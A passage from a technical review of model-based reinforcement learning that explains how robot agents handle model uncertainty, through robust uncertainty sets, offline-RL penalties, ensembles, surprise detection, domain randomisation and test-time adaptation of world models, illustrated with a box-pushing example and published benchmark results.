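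Three common distances between the model's probabilities P₀ and alternative probabilities P are the total variation distance introduced earlier, the *χ² divergence* Σ P₀ (1 − P/P₀)², and the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* Σ P log(P/P₀). Lowering the fast route's chance of success from 95 to 85 percent is a change of 0.10 in total variation, 0.21 in χ² and 0.07 in KL. The *radius* of a set is the largest distance it allows, so the same radius allows different changes in probability under each measure.

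| Set, with the same radius for every state and action | Samples relative to ordinary learning | For γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | (1−γ)/0.1 | 0.1 |
| χ², radius 1 | 1/(1−γ) | 100 |
| KL, radius at most (1−γ)² | 1 | 1 |
| KL, radius 1 | at least e/(1−γ) | at least 270 |

These figures ignore constant and logarithmic factors, so only their orders of magnitude are meaningful. The first two rows come from Shi and colleagues. With total variation, learning a robust policy never takes more samples than learning an ordinary one, and takes fewer once the radius exceeds 1−γ.

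A large uncertainty set makes the states more alike in value. In the worst case, every action has an added chance of up to σ, the set's radius, of leading to the worst state, so a good starting state helps for only about 1/σ steps. Shi and colleagues prove that the gap in value between the best and worst states is at most 1/(γσ) when σ exceeds 1−γ, where γ is the discount factor. For σ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is about 10, compared with up to 100 when the agent doesn't plan for the worst case. A smaller gap reduces the noise in the estimated values, so the agent needs fewer samples.

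The robust agent pursues a different objective, which happens to be easier to meet, so its policy is not necessarily better in the nominal world. In the two-route example, an agent with a large enough uncertainty set can choose the slow route with only a rough idea of how often the fast one fails.

Rare outcomes make learning harder with χ² sets. Suppose the model gives the box a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling off the table. A χ² set of radius 1 then includes worlds where the chance is about 1 percent, but if the model gives a chance of zero, the chance is zero in every world in the set. The agent therefore has to find out whether the fall is possible at all, which takes on the order of 10,000 samples. With a total variation set of radius 0.01, the worst-case chance is 1.01 percent if the model gives 1 in 10,000 and 1 percent if it gives zero, so whether the fall is possible in the model matters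 little. *ORVIT* (2025) extends the results to agents that must learn by acting and cannot choose which states to sample. Its bound on the number of samples for χ² sets still grows in proportion to the radius.

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) covers the KL case. For γ = 0.99, robustness requires no additional samples if the radius is below both 0.0001 and the smallest non-zero probability in the model. A radius of 0.0001 changes a 95 percent chance of success by only about 0.3 percentage points. Robust learning is provably harder once the radius is well above 0.01. Between these two values, the upper and lower bounds do not always match, so the number of extra samples needed there remains an open question.

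For very large KL sets the number of samples can fall again, so needing little data doesn't show that an uncertainty set is sensible. If p is the smallest non-zero probability in the model, a radius of log(1/p) or more lets the worst case put all the probability on the worst possible outcome. On the fast route, p is 0.05 and this happens at a radius of 3, where the route's worst-case value is −20. The agent then only has to know which outcomes are possible, which takes about 1/p samples per state and action, however accurate its plan has to be.

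Even with total variation, robustness can require more data if the radius may differ between states. In *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) allow any radius up to σ for each state and action, and measure success by the average reward per step. Let H be the *bias span*, roughly how much more total reward the agent collects from the best starting state than from the worst. If H is the same in the nominal and the robust problem, the number of samples needed is proportional to H when the tolerated error is larger than about σH, and to H + σH² when it is smaller. For H = 100 and σ = 0.1, H + σH² is 11 times H. This result probably differs from that of Shi and colleagues because some states may now have no uncertainty, so the worst case no longer makes all states more alike.

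In practice, robust methods often do lose efficiency. *MBDP* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the pessimistic way such methods use their data. For robustness, its own agent ignores the simulated steps with the highest rewards. Ignoring the best 20 percent can change a policy's predicted return by up to 30 percent of the maximum. To regain efficiency, the agent also ignores the least accurate of several learned models, which makes it somewhat less robust again. Designers can adjust the share of steps and the share of models it ignores. The algorithm that Shi and colleagues analyse keeps every sample and changes only how it calculates values, so some of the loss in practice may come from discarding data rather than from the worst-case goal.

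### Choosing the set

A common objection to robust planning is that the uncertainty set is arbitrary. Shi and colleagues themselves say it is "hand-picked" in many cases. The two-route example shows how much can depend on a few percentage points. Dann and colleagues add that robust control often needs a set defined in advance, which a learned model does not provide.

Dean and colleagues' method partly answers this objection because it derives the set from the data. More trials shrink the set, so the robot becomes less cautious as it learns. But the guarantee holds only as long as the true system lies in the estimated set, as *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes. The robot can use the trials to estimate its uncertainty about the table it practised on, but not to predict how slippery that table will be after someone waxes it. To cover such changes, designers have to know something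 about how tables vary and choose how much variation to allow for, as they do when they train an agent in randomised simulations.

Dann and colleagues avoid the uncertainty set by making the model robust instead of the policy. They look for the policy whose predicted return is furthest from its real return, then correct the model errors it exposes. Finding this policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with the model's error at each step as the reward. In their experiments, prediction errors fell by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most for the return, and policies trained only in simulation performed nearly optimally in the real environment. The corrected model is harder to exploit, but it offers no protection if the world later changes.

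Another objection is that worst-case plans are too pessimistic. The impossible mixture of rough and slippery patches and the very large KL sets both support this objection. Yang and colleagues prove that some policy that is optimal for the nominal model has a worst-case average reward within σH of the best possible, where H is the bias span of the nominal problem. If σ is 0.001 and H is 20, this policy loses at most 0.02 per step in the worst case, with rewards between 0 and 1. A designer who can accept that loss doesn't need a robust plan.

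The algorithm makes this choice from the data. It computes ordinary and robust policies for a range of discount factors, makes a cautious estimate of each policy's worst-case average reward, and keeps the policy with the highest estimate, which may be an ordinary one. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs no more samples than the best possible method, even without being given the bias spans in advance.

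An uncertainty set of the same size everywhere may also fail to prevent model exploitation. In the earlier maze, the model wrongly predicted that the agent could reach the goal in three steps instead of seven by walking through a wall. Suppose a total variation set adds the same chance of failure, σ, to every step, and that a failure ends the attempt with nothing. The shortcut is then worth 0.81(1−σ)³ and the real route 0.53(1−σ)⁷. At σ = 0.1 these come to 0.59 and 0.25, so the planner prefers the shortcut even more strongly, because the real route has more steps that could fail. A KL or χ² set of any size would not help, because it excludes outcomes to which the model assigns zero probability, such as hitting the wall. If the set covers only the step through the wall, a total variation radius above 0.34 is enough to make the real route worth more, but the agent must first know that the model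 is unreliable at that step.

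## How can an agent use its own uncertainty?

In the maze example, an estimate of *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, can warn the planner that the model is unreliable at the wall. With that warning, the planner would give up the shortcut. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this uncertainty from randomness in the world, which more data can't remove. If the robot has pushed the middle of the box 1,000 times and the box turned 100 times, nobody can say whether the next push will turn it, but the model's estimate of a 10 percent chance is good. Near the edge of the table, where the robot has never pushed the box, any estimate is close to a guess.

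An agent can use its uncertainty to avoid situations that its model predicts badly, to improve the model there, or to switch from the model to a simpler controller.

### Disagreement among models

The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks on the same recordings, each from different random starting weights. This group is an *ensemble*. Where there are many recordings, training pushes all the networks towards the same prediction. Where there are few or none, their predictions can differ widely. Ni and colleagues measure the disagreement as

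u(s, a) = the standard deviation of μ₁(s, a), …, μ_N(s, a)

where μₙ is the average outcome that network n predicts. For a push in the middle of the table, five networks might predict slides of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 cm, which gives an uncertainty of 0.06 cm. For a push near the edge they might predict 0, 2, 3, 5 and 8 cm, which gives 2.7 cm.

More networks give a better estimate of uncertainty. When Ni and colleagues cut their ensemble from 100 networks to 20 and then to 5, the average score on simulated walking and running fell from 80.1 to 71.6 and then to 65.9. Training all 100 took about six hours on one graphics processor because each network was small, but training 100 copies of a video model with two billion parameters would be impractical.

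Disagreement among the networks can't reveal an error that they all share. Suppose each network's prediction is the true value plus a shared error of 3 cm and an individual error. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 cm, the measured uncertainty is 0.2 cm, however many networks there are.

Faulty data can cause a shared error. Every network trained on DINO-WM's mislabelled positions would learn the same mistake, which may be why penalising disagreement among five predictors helped less on Wall than correcting the labels did. Networks can also share an error because they all lack the same information, such as the position of a weight inside the box.

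A change in the world can have the same effect. If someone waxes the table and it looks the same as before, all the networks will still predict that the box slides as far as it used to. Disagreement can therefore reveal unfamiliar situations, but it may not reveal new physics in a situation that looks familiar. The poor results of novelty scores on plans selected by a planner suggest that disagreement is also less reliable for those plans.

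### Subtracting a penalty

Avoiding uncertain situations matters most in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. Two methods from 2020 became the standard examples. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the reward r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent then trains on simulated steps as usual, but with the reduced rewards.

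With the right penalty weight λ, a policy's penalised return in the simulation is never higher than its real return. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, and the uncertainty estimate u(s, a) is at least the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state probabilities. As in the simulation lemma, the model's error at one step can raise the predicted return by at most γu/(1−γ). Setting λ = γ/(1−γ) subtracts this amount at every simulated step, so the penalties remove at least as much return as the errors could add.

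For γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error of only 1 percent cancels almost the whole reward for a step. The guarantee also requires a u that is never too small, which nobody has for a neural network. MOPO's practical version uses the variance the networks predict for the next state. As *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out, this was the only estimate MOPO's designers tried, and later researchers compared others. In practice, engineers have to tune λ.

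The choice of λ can decide which plan the agent picks. In this example, the agent has three options: the fast route along the edge of the table, with a predicted return of 8.5; the slow route through the middle, with a predicted return of 7; and a single hard shove, which does not appear in any recording. The uncertainties and real returns are invented, and the calculation ignores discounting.

| Plan | Predicted return | Total uncertainty | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 2 | Real return |
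|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard shove | 10 | 8 | **10** | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| Edge | 8.5 | 2 | 8.5 | **7.5** | 4.5 | 8 |
| Middle | 7 | 0.5 | 7 | 6.75 | **6** | 7 |

The agent picks the shove if λ is below 0.25, the edge if λ is between 0.25 and 1, and the middle if λ is above 1. Too small a penalty lowers the real return by 8 points, and too large a penalty lowers it by 1.

Suppose the networks share an error about the shove, so its estimated uncertainty is 1 instead of 8. The shove scores higher than the edge route for every λ. The agent rejects the shove only when λ is above 6, and it then takes the middle route. Because the penalty depends on the accuracy of the uncertainty estimate, no value of λ now leads to the best plan.

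### Stopping the simulation

*MOReL* (2020) classifies each action in a given situation as known or unknown. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an action counts as unknown if the predictions of any two networks in the ensemble differ by more than a threshold. In *MOReL*'s simulation, an unknown action earns a reward of −κ, a large negative number, and moves the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave.

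In the example, suppose each of the ten pushes on the edge route has an uncertainty of 0.2, and each of the ten on the middle route has 0.05. With a threshold of 1, only the shove leads to HALT, and the agent takes the edge route at its full predicted return of 8.5. With a threshold of 0.1, the edge route leads to HALT too. The threshold therefore has to be chosen as carefully as λ.

Yu and colleagues saw an advantage in MOPO's softer penalty, which lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar situations. In MOReL, a single unknown step ends the simulation. However, a high reward later in the plan can outweigh MOPO's penalty for one very uncertain step.

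Both methods are still in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulations much as MOReL does, but assigns a reward of zero from then on instead of a large negative one. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots, which an overconfident policy can damage.

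### What the penalty was really fixing

If these penalties only corrected model errors, a perfect model would make them unnecessary. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics. The uncertainty is then zero everywhere, so the penalties disappear and all the methods that use them become the same algorithm. The table compares MOBILE, a leading penalty-based method, with RAVL, which the paper introduces. A score of 100 is about expert level.

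| Recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Halfcheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
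| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

Perfect predictions barely changed performance on two of the halfcheetah datasets, but performance collapsed on all three walker datasets and two of the hopper datasets.

The cause is the short simulations. Suppose all recordings show the box in the middle of the table, and each simulation lasts five pushes. The box can reach some positions only on the fifth push. Sims and colleagues call these *edge-of-reach* states. The agent uses its estimate of their value to judge the fifth push, but it never simulates a push from them, so it never corrects the estimate. If the agent overestimates a position's value, it learns to steer the box there, and the error spreads to the values of all the positions on the way.

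To confirm this, the researchers built a small task in which a point moves on a plane. With exact dynamics and simulations of 10 steps instead of the full 30, the value estimates grew without limit and the agent ignored the reward. The agent succeeded when they inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up just 0.4 percent of the states used in training. In the walking tasks with a learned model, predicted rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain the exploding values, but they stayed below 10.

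Penalties on model uncertainty help with this problem by accident, because edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the recordings, where the networks also disagree. RAVL applies caution to the values instead. It trains several Q-functions and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

The result therefore supports moving the caution rather than removing it. Sims and colleagues add that models for these benchmarks are already very accurate. An agent on a real robot with a poor model may need both kinds of caution.

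### Learning without a penalty

Ni and colleagues question whether an agent should avoid uncertain actions. In their simplest example, an agent chooses between two levers 100 times. All the recordings show the first lever, which pays out half the time. The second could be better or worse, and the ensemble's uncertainty about it is roughly ten times as high. If λ is large enough, the agent always pulls the first lever, even if the second is better.

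Their alternative is to treat each network in the ensemble as one possible world and train a policy with memory to do well on average across them. Suppose such a policy tries the second lever ten times and then always settles on the better one. If the second lever pays out 90 percent of the time, the agent collects 90 on average instead of 50. If it pays out only 10 percent of the time, the agent collects 46, a loss of 4. But if one pull of the wrong lever breaks the machine, the cautious agent is better.

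NEUBAY, an agent for more realistic tasks, still depends on uncertainty to decide when to stop its long simulations. Unlike MOReL, it applies no penalty when a simulation stops, and it uses the estimated value of the last state for the rest of the return.

Ni and colleagues also added MOPO-style penalties to NEUBAY and changed nothing else. The table gives average scores, with λ scaled to the average uncertainty in each dataset.

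| Tasks | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (D4RL) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running (NeoRL) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Maze with a four-legged robot | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Large penalties lowered scores on average, but a suitable penalty helped a lot on some datasets. On one set of hopper recordings, it raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best λ differed between datasets, and finding it required trials in the real environment, which an offline agent is supposed to do without. NEUBAY also relied on such trials, to tune two other settings for each dataset. This practice is common in the field, so published scores for either approach are probably higher than an engineer with only recordings could achieve.

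NEUBAY's performance also depended on the quality and variety of the recordings. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with poor behaviour and on 5 of 7 with mediocre behaviour in reasonably varied situations. On recordings of mediocre behaviour in a narrow range of situations, it was among the best on only 3 of 15. Its designers suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical. For the box-pushing robot, whether to use penalties would depend on whether it could recover from an unfamiliar push that went wrong.

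### Asking which prediction looks real

An agent that avoids uncertain situations never learns what happens in them. RENEW, the method behind the maze example, uses uncertainty to select which predictions need correcting. It shows a person two imagined sequences, and the person picks the more physically realistic one. If the person instead picked the one that was better at the task, they might choose the shortcut through the wall because it is faster.

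Each answer trains the world model directly. In the experiments of Bhamidipaty and colleagues, a sequence is a single step. If the model gives the two outcomes probabilities p and q, the training method treats

p / (p + q)

as the model's probability that a person will prefer the first. Suppose the model gives "the agent stays in front of the wall" a probability of 0.2 and "the agent passes through" a probability of 0.8. It then predicts with 80 percent probability that the person will choose the impossible outcome. When the person chooses the other one, training raises the probability of staying and lowers that of passing through.

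An answer contains at most one bit of information. Models trained from scratch on randomly chosen questions needed about a million answers to match a thousand recorded steps. At five seconds per answer, that is almost 1,400 hours of work.

The method is more practical for repairing a model that is already mostly right. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models on 500 recorded steps each and then corrected them with 1,600 answers, which a person could give in a little over two hours. RENEW started most of its questions from states where three networks disagreed. The table gives the percentage of steps the models predicted correctly.

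| Maze size | Before repair | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In the 10 × 10 maze, RENEW cut the share of wrong predictions from 12.4 to 2.8 percent. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, training on 100,000 answers to random questions made the model worse, while RENEW improved it. Training on answers to random questions can overwrite predictions that were already correct.

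But a program, not a person, answered these questions. It compared each prediction with the true outcome and never made a mistake. People would find some questions harder than others. Anyone can see that a box should not pass through a gripper, but few people could say whether it should slide 20 or 22 cm. Targeting also failed in two simple tasks with continuous motion. With the label setting that had worked best in the mazes, targeted questions led to larger errors than random ones, because disagreement was a less reliable sign of error in those two tasks.

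The experiments measured prediction error and uncertainty, not how well an agent plans with the repaired model. A maze model that is 97 percent correct may still contain a false shortcut, and a long enough search could find it.

### Collecting data where the model is weak

If the agent can still act in the world, it can collect the missing data itself. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied this with a video world model of 350 million parameters, trained on 200 simulated tasks. By *hallucination* they mean a simulation that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. They distinguish three kinds:

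- The encoder turns an unfamiliar scene into a familiar one. For example, it may replace the walls of a new maze with those of a maze from the training data.
- The predictor ignores the action, so every push leads to much the same future.
- A longer simulation drifts into impossible events, such as a ball jumping back into play after a goal.

They also found three warning signals that need only one model. The first turns the predicted features into a picture, encodes the picture again and measures how much the features have changed. This model refines each prediction in several small steps, and the second signal measures how much the prediction still changes in the later steps. The third repeats a prediction with different random noise and measures the spread of the results. Fast scenes raise all three signals, so the researchers divide each by the amount of motion.

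Each signal's rank correlation with the quality of the model's simulations had an absolute value of about 0.80 on 9,000 sequences that the model had not trained on. These sequences came from recordings, though, and the plans that a planner rates highest are a harder test.

For ten new tasks, Hansen and Wang had the agent simulate possible action sequences and carry out the one with the highest value of the first warning signal. In effect, the agent looked for situations that MOPO would avoid. After 50 runs per task, they trained the model further on the resulting data and used it with a cross-entropy planner. They did the same with data from other sources.

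| New data | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Runs without any movement | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions with the highest warning signal | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All of these | 0.390 |

The targeted runs produced 57 percent of the improvement that expert data did, without an expert. Adding either of the two least informative kinds of data led to lower scores than adding no data. Each score comes from only three test runs per task, so small differences mean little.

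Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination comes mainly from missing data. Their results support this for the tasks they tested, but more recordings with DINO-WM's faulty position labels would have reinforced its error. All the tests were also run in simulation, and a real robot that seeks out the pushes it predicts worst may often knock boxes off the table.

### Noticing a surprise

The methods so far estimate uncertainty before the agent acts. An agent can also compare each new observation with its prediction. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) does this with DreamerV3, whose world model makes two estimates of its internal state at every step, one before it receives the new image and one after. The *surprise* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

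surprise = KL(estimate with the new image ‖ estimate without it)

An agent's surprise rises as researchers add noise to its sensors. If the agent has several sensors, it can compute the surprise for each one separately and ignore those that would disturb its estimate most. Sorting the sensors this way takes much less computation than testing every combination, and it worked about as well. During training, the researchers hid random sensors from the agent so that a missing sensor would not cause surprise.

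An agent with only one camera can't switch to another, so it first checks how well its model can reconstruct the image. If the error is more than five standard deviations above normal, the agent tries to remove the noise and checks again. If the image still fails, the agent ignores it and acts on its predicted state until a new image passes. The prediction drifts, so this can work only for short interruptions. In simulated driving on a four-lane road, the method scored higher than the unmodified agent and two other defences under every type of noise tested. Increasing the share of bad images did more harm than strengthening the noise in each one.

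Training a network to recognise bad images might seem simpler. A 2025 version of *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* compares such a detector, trained only on random (Gaussian) noise, with one based on surprise. These are the average driving scores with 75 percent of the images corrupted:

| Type of corruption | Trained detector | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 571.9 | 241.7 |
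| Blocked view | 483.5 | 275.6 |
| Colour fringes | −188.4 | 105.5 |
| Jumps in brightness | −466.1 | 71.7 |
| Glare | −578.1 | 100.4 |

The scores vary a lot between runs, but the pattern is clear. The trained detector did better on the noise it was trained on and on blocked views, but failed badly on the other three types. Surprise never did as well as the trained detector at its best, but its average score stayed positive.

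Nearly all these tests involve faulty sensors in a world that has not changed. A waxed table would also cause a surprise, because the box would slide further than predicted. An agent that then ignored its camera and trusted its model would be making a mistake. A second sensor can help the agent distinguish a faulty sensor from a changed world. If the side and wrist cameras both show the box in the same unexpected place, the model is more likely to be wrong than the cameras.

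### Handing over control

When an agent can trust neither its sensors nor its model, it can switch to a simpler *fallback controller*. A robot arm might stop, or push the box slowly and correct its direction after every centimetre. Zollicoffer and colleagues mention a car pulling over, but their main method keeps the same policy and changes only the state estimate that the policy receives.

The idea comes partly from neuroscience. In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain has one system for planning and another for habits, and that the system with the more certain estimate controls behaviour. Planning makes better use of limited experience, so it should control behaviour at first, while habits become reliable with long practice. For a robot, a habit is a useful fallback only if the change has not made the habit out of date too, as moving the marker would.

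When to hand over depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose the planner earns 8.5 when its model is right and −20 when it is wrong, and a slow fallback controller earns 5 in either case. A false alarm then costs 3.5 and a missed one costs 25. The robot should hand over whenever the probability that the model is wrong exceeds

3.5 / (3.5 + 25) ≈ 12 percent

so it should often hand over even though the model is probably right.

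False alarms can still outnumber correct ones, because failures are rare. Suppose the model is wrong in 10 of 1,000 attempts, and a detector catches 9 of them but also raises an alarm in 5 percent of the other 990. About 85 percent of its alarms are then false. The 9 correct alarms save 225 points and the roughly 50 false ones lose 173, so the detector gains points overall. If its false alarm rate rises above 6.5 percent, the robot does better without it.

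## Can an agent correct its model after the world changes?

A fallback controller limits the damage from a wrong model, but the model stays wrong. If someone permanently moves the weight inside the box, a robot that relies on its fallback will keep pushing slowly. Its designers could instead prepare it for many possible worlds, or the robot could correct its model from what it observes after the change.

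### Training on many worlds

*Domain randomisation* means varying a simulator's settings during training so that the agent learns behaviour that works under many of them. It maximises the average return over the sampled worlds, whereas the robust planner described earlier maximises the worst return.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) randomized the simulator's physics to train a robot arm to push a puck to a target, a task much like the one with the box. They varied 95 quantities, including the masses of the arm's parts, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. The policy trained only in simulation, but it performed about as well on the real arm.

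A policy that performs well in one simulated world can fail outside it. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without randomisation survived 95 percent of its runs in one simulated test. The real bicycle, which vibrates strongly, fell over immediately when controlled by such policies.

Designers still have to choose how much to vary. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges for a walking robot. The error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.20 with the middle one and 0.27 with the wide one. A wide range tends to produce cautious behaviour, much like a large uncertainty set. *Physical AI* points out that even a range containing the true value may help little if the simulator rarely draws values near it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement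 Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the important quantities first and randomising only what remains uncertain.

Planners don't seem to benefit less from randomisation than other agents do. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found no evidence of a difference in how well randomisation suits TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model, and SAC, which is model-free. Randomising over a narrow range often helped, but widening the range could reduce the gain.

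### Why one model learns the average

Suppose the designers train a world model on boxes with a hidden weight, on the left in half of them and on the right in the other half. The same push turns the box 10 degrees one way or 10 degrees the other, and the boxes look identical. If the model predicts a turn of m degrees, its average squared error is

½(10 − m)² + ½(−10 − m)² = 100 + m²

The error is smallest at m = 0, so the model learns to predict that the box goes straight, which happens in neither world. More data can't fix this, because this is already the best prediction for a model that can't distinguish the boxes.

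Pinon, Orsini and colleagues (2026), in *LeMémoire*, give the general form. If h stands for the last few images and actions, w for a world and z′ for the features of the next image, the predictor with the smallest squared error is

P*(h) = Σ p(w | h) E[z′ | h, w]

This is the average outcome in each world, weighted by how probable that world is given h. It's biased in every world that differs from the average. More varied training can therefore make a planner worse. The released LeWorldModel, trained in one world, solved 64.9 percent of Push-T problems in moderately changed worlds. A copy trained further on 5,200 different worlds solved 56.3 percent.

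A model that predicts probabilities avoids the false average by giving each turn a probability of one half. That is correct for the mixture of boxes, but it doesn't help the robot decide where to push this particular box.

The current state sometimes reveals the hidden quantity. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measured how much a model's next prediction would improve if the model were given the identity of its world. In a grid world with a hidden wind, the improvement was 0.871 on their scale when averaged over all interior positions, but only 0.077 over the positions that a randomly moving agent visited. The wind had already blown the agent to one side, so its position revealed the wind's direction. When the researchers moved the agent to a random place every two steps, the figure rose to 0.723. An agent can therefore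 do well in randomised worlds without being able to work out which world it is in. The hidden weight is a harder case, because the box's position reveals nothing about the weight until the box has started to turn.

Peng and colleagues gave their policy a memory of past states and actions so that it could, in effect, infer the puck's friction from how the puck had responded so far. Policies with a memory handled more variation in training than policies without one.

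### Three attempts with a moved weight

Suliga and colleagues tested whether a finished model can adapt to a change it never trained for. In one test, they hid a weight on the right side of the box. In another, they laid a cloth under half of the track, so one side of the box dragged more than the other. The real robot's success rate fell from 86.7 percent to 0 with the weight and to 3.3 percent with the cloth.

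Their remedy is a *residual correction*, a small learned adjustment to the output of an unchanged model:

1. The researchers add small networks inside the predictor and one more that adjusts its final prediction. Together these have 4.5 percent as many parameters as the predictor, and at first they have no effect.
2. The robot attempts the task three times, which yields only 24 camera frames.
3. After each attempt, training adjusts the added networks so that the corrected predictions come closer to the features of the images that really followed.
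4. The added networks then stay fixed, and the robot plans as before with the corrected predictions.

The training needs no rewards and no information about what changed. These are the success rates in percent:

| Method | Simulation, weight moved | Real robot, weight moved | Real robot, cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Retraining the original weights | 28.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
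| LoRA, a compact change to the original weights | 32.7 | 30.0 | 66.7 |
| Residual correction | 56.7 | 90.0 | 100.0 |

Each figure for the real robot comes from 30 runs. The simulated figures are averages over three repetitions. The simulated figure for the residual correction has a standard deviation of 13 points, so results from this little data depend a good deal on luck.

A control experiment shows that the fall in prediction error explains little of the correction's success. Suliga and colleagues trained a second correction in the same way, but on the ordinary box. It achieved 95.3 percent of the first correction's error reduction for the side camera and 71.7 percent for the wrist camera. With the weight moved, however, it succeeded in only 6 percent of simulated runs, compared with 72 percent for the correction trained on the moved weight. (Both figures come from one repetition with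 50 runs.) Most of the error that the corrections removed came from a general mismatch unrelated to the weight, and whether the box arrived depended on the small remainder. This is an extreme form of the objective mismatch discussed earlier, since the two corrections would have seemed almost equally good if judged by prediction error alone.

The correction still worked when the box colour, table or background changed, with success rates between 54 and 84 percent. But a correction learned in simulation never succeeded on the real robot, and one learned on the real robot succeeded at most 10 percent of the time in simulation. Each correction evidently fits one set-up and does not describe how weights turn boxes in general.

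### Updating the model while acting

An agent can also adapt in the middle of an attempt. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) trains a latent world model for one small step each time the agent replans. Each step uses the five most recent transitions and changes only the last layers of the encoder and the predictor. The agent returns to the original model when the attempt ends.

Adaptation produced only small gains when the physics changed. In a maze, it raised success from 82.0 to 86.7 percent when the agent's mass was cut to a fifth, and from 76.0 to 78.7 percent when damping was twenty times higher. Both differences are within about two standard deviations of the results. The unadapted model may have performed well because it receives three past frames, which already contain evidence about the physics. By contrast, adaptation nearly doubled success with blocks of unfamiliar shapes.

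*JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) keeps changes to the model from one attempt to the next for 500 attempts. It updates only the predictor, while the encoder and a network that scores predicted states stay fixed. The eight tests include commands rotated by 90 degrees and a block that moves at right angles to the push. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.267 without adaptation, 0.297 with AdaJEPA's procedure and 0.678 with JEPA-TTT. The 0.678 figure uses the best of ten checkpoints for each test, and JEPA-TTT's average over the whole period was 0.571. The model's prediction error fell by 83 percent.

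With the same number of updates, JEPA-TTT scored 0.729 when it kept the changes between attempts and 0.289 when it discarded them after each attempt. A few transitions from one attempt apparently contain too little information about a large change. A model-free policy that continued to learn from the true rewards, which JEPA-TTT never received, scored 0.307 after the same number of attempts. This supports the view that a world model helps an agent adapt with less experience.

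Keeping the updates can also make a model much worse. When Pinon and colleagues let AdaJEPA's updates accumulate, success on Push-T fell by 21 to 59 points, depending on the kind of change. JEPA-TTT takes steps a tenth as large and keeps the encoder fixed, which probably explains much of the difference in results. Pinon and colleagues also tried smaller steps with a fixed encoder and a store of all past transitions. This did no harm, but after up to 150 attempts it was hardly better than not adapting.

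### Why an agent can stay wrong about better actions

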